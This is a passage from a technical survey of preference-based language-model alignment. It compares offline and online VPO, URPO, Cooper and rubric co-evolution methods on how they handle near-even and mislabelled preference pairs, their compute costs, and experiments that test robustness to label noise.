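In offline VPO, the target for a pair with a single label depends on the calibration distribution. If that distribution consists of the recorded winners, the loss has the same form as Liu and colleagues' loss, with the same target of 100%. If it is the reference policy, the extra term is the forward KL penalty in Fisch and colleagues' pessimistic DPO, and the target is finite. When the reference policy splits its probability evenly between the two summaries and $\beta = 0.1$, the target margin is about $\log(2/a - 1)$, where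 $a$ is $\alpha$ divided by the number of pairs. The margin is 2.20 with $a = 0.2$. With the setting in Cen and colleagues' offline theorem, it is 6.2 for 60,000 pairs, which implies a 99.8% preference. In all these cases, the near-even and clear pairs have the same target, and a flipped label reverses its direction.

Online VPO handles near-even pairs better because it keeps collecting votes. In each round, the policy writes two responses to a prompt, a person or a scoring model picks one, and the policy trains on all the comparisons so far. The bonus pushes the policy to try responses whose reward is still uncertain. If the policy keeps writing similar responses, later votes can outnumber an early flipped vote or show that people are split. More votes would not correct errors that all the annotators share.

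Both versions have guarantees for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. The offline shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ if the data cover good responses. Online, the total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so the average per round falls. However, the online bound includes a factor of $e^{2C + C/\beta}$, where $C$ limits the size of the reward's parameters. For $C = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 160,000.

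Cen and colleagues' simulations are the closest these methods have come to a test on near-even preferences. One simulation has ten possible responses with true rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. If the labels follow Bradley–Terry, as in the theory, no response beats another more than 73% of the time. Averaged over 50 runs, offline VPO came closer to the best policy than plain maximum likelihood did, and online VPO did slightly worse in the first 100 rounds but better in the long run. The offline language-model test took its labels from the answer key to multiple-choice science questions, so a good result there is not evidence about noisy preferences.

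### One model that answers and scores

Some methods from 2025 and 2026 keep an explicit reward and update it while the policy trains. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a single language model as both policy and reward model. This model writes its scores as text, unlike DRDO's student, which has a separate output for rewards.

Each training batch mixes three kinds of data. On problems with checkable answers, a rule supplies the reward. On preference data, the model scores the recorded responses, and its reward is Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs it puts in the recorded order minus the share it reverses. On open-ended prompts, the model writes several answers and uses its own scores for them as rewards. GRPO trains all three tasks by comparing each output's reward with the average of its group.

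With two responses, $\tau$ is 1 for the recorded order, −1 for the reverse and 0 for a tie. Always ranking the first summary higher therefore earns an average of 0.10 on the near-even pair and 0.80 on the clear one. Both averages are higher than the 0 for a tie, so even with unlimited votes, the model would learn to put the majority's choice first on the near-even pair. Scores of 8.1 and 8.0 earn as much as scores of 9 and 1, so this task does not train the size of the gap between scores, although the gap later affects the rewards on open-ended prompts.

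Flipped labels do less harm with GRPO than with DPO. Suppose the model scores the clear pair ten times and ranks the first summary higher in nine. In the usual form of GRPO, which also divides by the group's standard deviation, a correct label gives those nine outputs an advantage of 0.33 each and the other one −3. A flipped label produces the same numbers with opposite signs. Apart from GRPO's clipping and KL penalty, correct and flipped labels have equal and opposite effects, so the more common kind determines the direction of training. At the same level of confidence, DPO would give a flipped label nine times the weight of a correct one. If all ten outputs agree, their rewards are equal and the label has no effect, whether it is right or wrong.

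Lu and colleagues compared URPO with training against a separate reward model, starting from Qwen2.5-7B. URPO scored higher on AlpacaEval (44.8 against 42.2), on an average of reasoning tests (35.7 against 32.7) and on RewardBench (85.2 against 83.6). These figures measure general ability, and the tolerance of flips described here is inferred only from the form of the reward. Lu and colleagues argue that human preference data keep the scores from drifting towards the model's own biases. A bias shared by the annotators would still pass into the scores and then into the answers.

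*Cooper* (2025) trains the policy and the reward model as separate networks and updates both in each round. The policy first answers questions with known solutions and trains on the reward model's scores. A rule then picks a correct answer, an assistant model writes a wrong one, and the reward model trains on the pair. The method avoids human label noise, but only on tasks where an answer is clearly right or wrong.

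Two newer methods revise written scoring criteria during training. *EvoRS* (2026) re-evaluates its whole reward system after a set number of policy updates, using the policy's recent responses as evidence. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) switches to improving its rubric, a list of criteria, when the rewards stop distinguishing between responses. This is useful when the policy already meets the easy criteria. But equally good responses should get the same score, so when two responses are nearly equal in quality, such a method could treat a correct tie as a failure and learn to exaggerate a small difference.

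*Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) puts a scoring output and a language output on one network, much like DRDO's teacher. Sharing a network doesn't make the method joint, because the language output explains scores for edited images and the method trains no policy.

### Memory, sampling and tests of noise

The strictly joint methods differ greatly in the computing resources they need. The table gives the number of full-sized networks each method uses during policy training, excluding the value network that PPO usually adds.

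| Method | Networks trained | Frozen networks | New responses during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRDO, for comparison | policy | none, if the teacher's scores are precomputed | none |
| AIHF | policy and reward model | initial policy | every round |
| Liu and colleagues' method | policy | reference policy | none |
| Offline VPO | policy | reference policy | none, if the calibration responses are fixed |
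| Online VPO | policy | reference policy | two per prompt, with a new preference |
| URPO | one shared model | reference policy | answers and written scores |
| *Cooper* | policy and reward model | reference policy and assistant model | a group of answers, plus a wrong one from the assistant |

Li and colleagues couldn't run the PPO version of AIHF at 7 billion parameters on eight 40-gigabyte A100 processors, so they replaced PPO with rounds of DPO. In each round, they generated several new responses, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became the winner and loser. The 7B results therefore come from a variant that needs less computation than the method in the theorem.

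Testing the effect of noise directly takes comparatively little effort. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) reversed up to 40% of the labels by hand and compared losses for reward models and policies at each noise level. It noted that the original data already contained errors. The same procedure would work for any method in the table that uses recorded preference labels. Running AIHF on flipped pairs with clean demonstrations would show whether the demonstrations keep the policy stable, as the pooling formula predicts.
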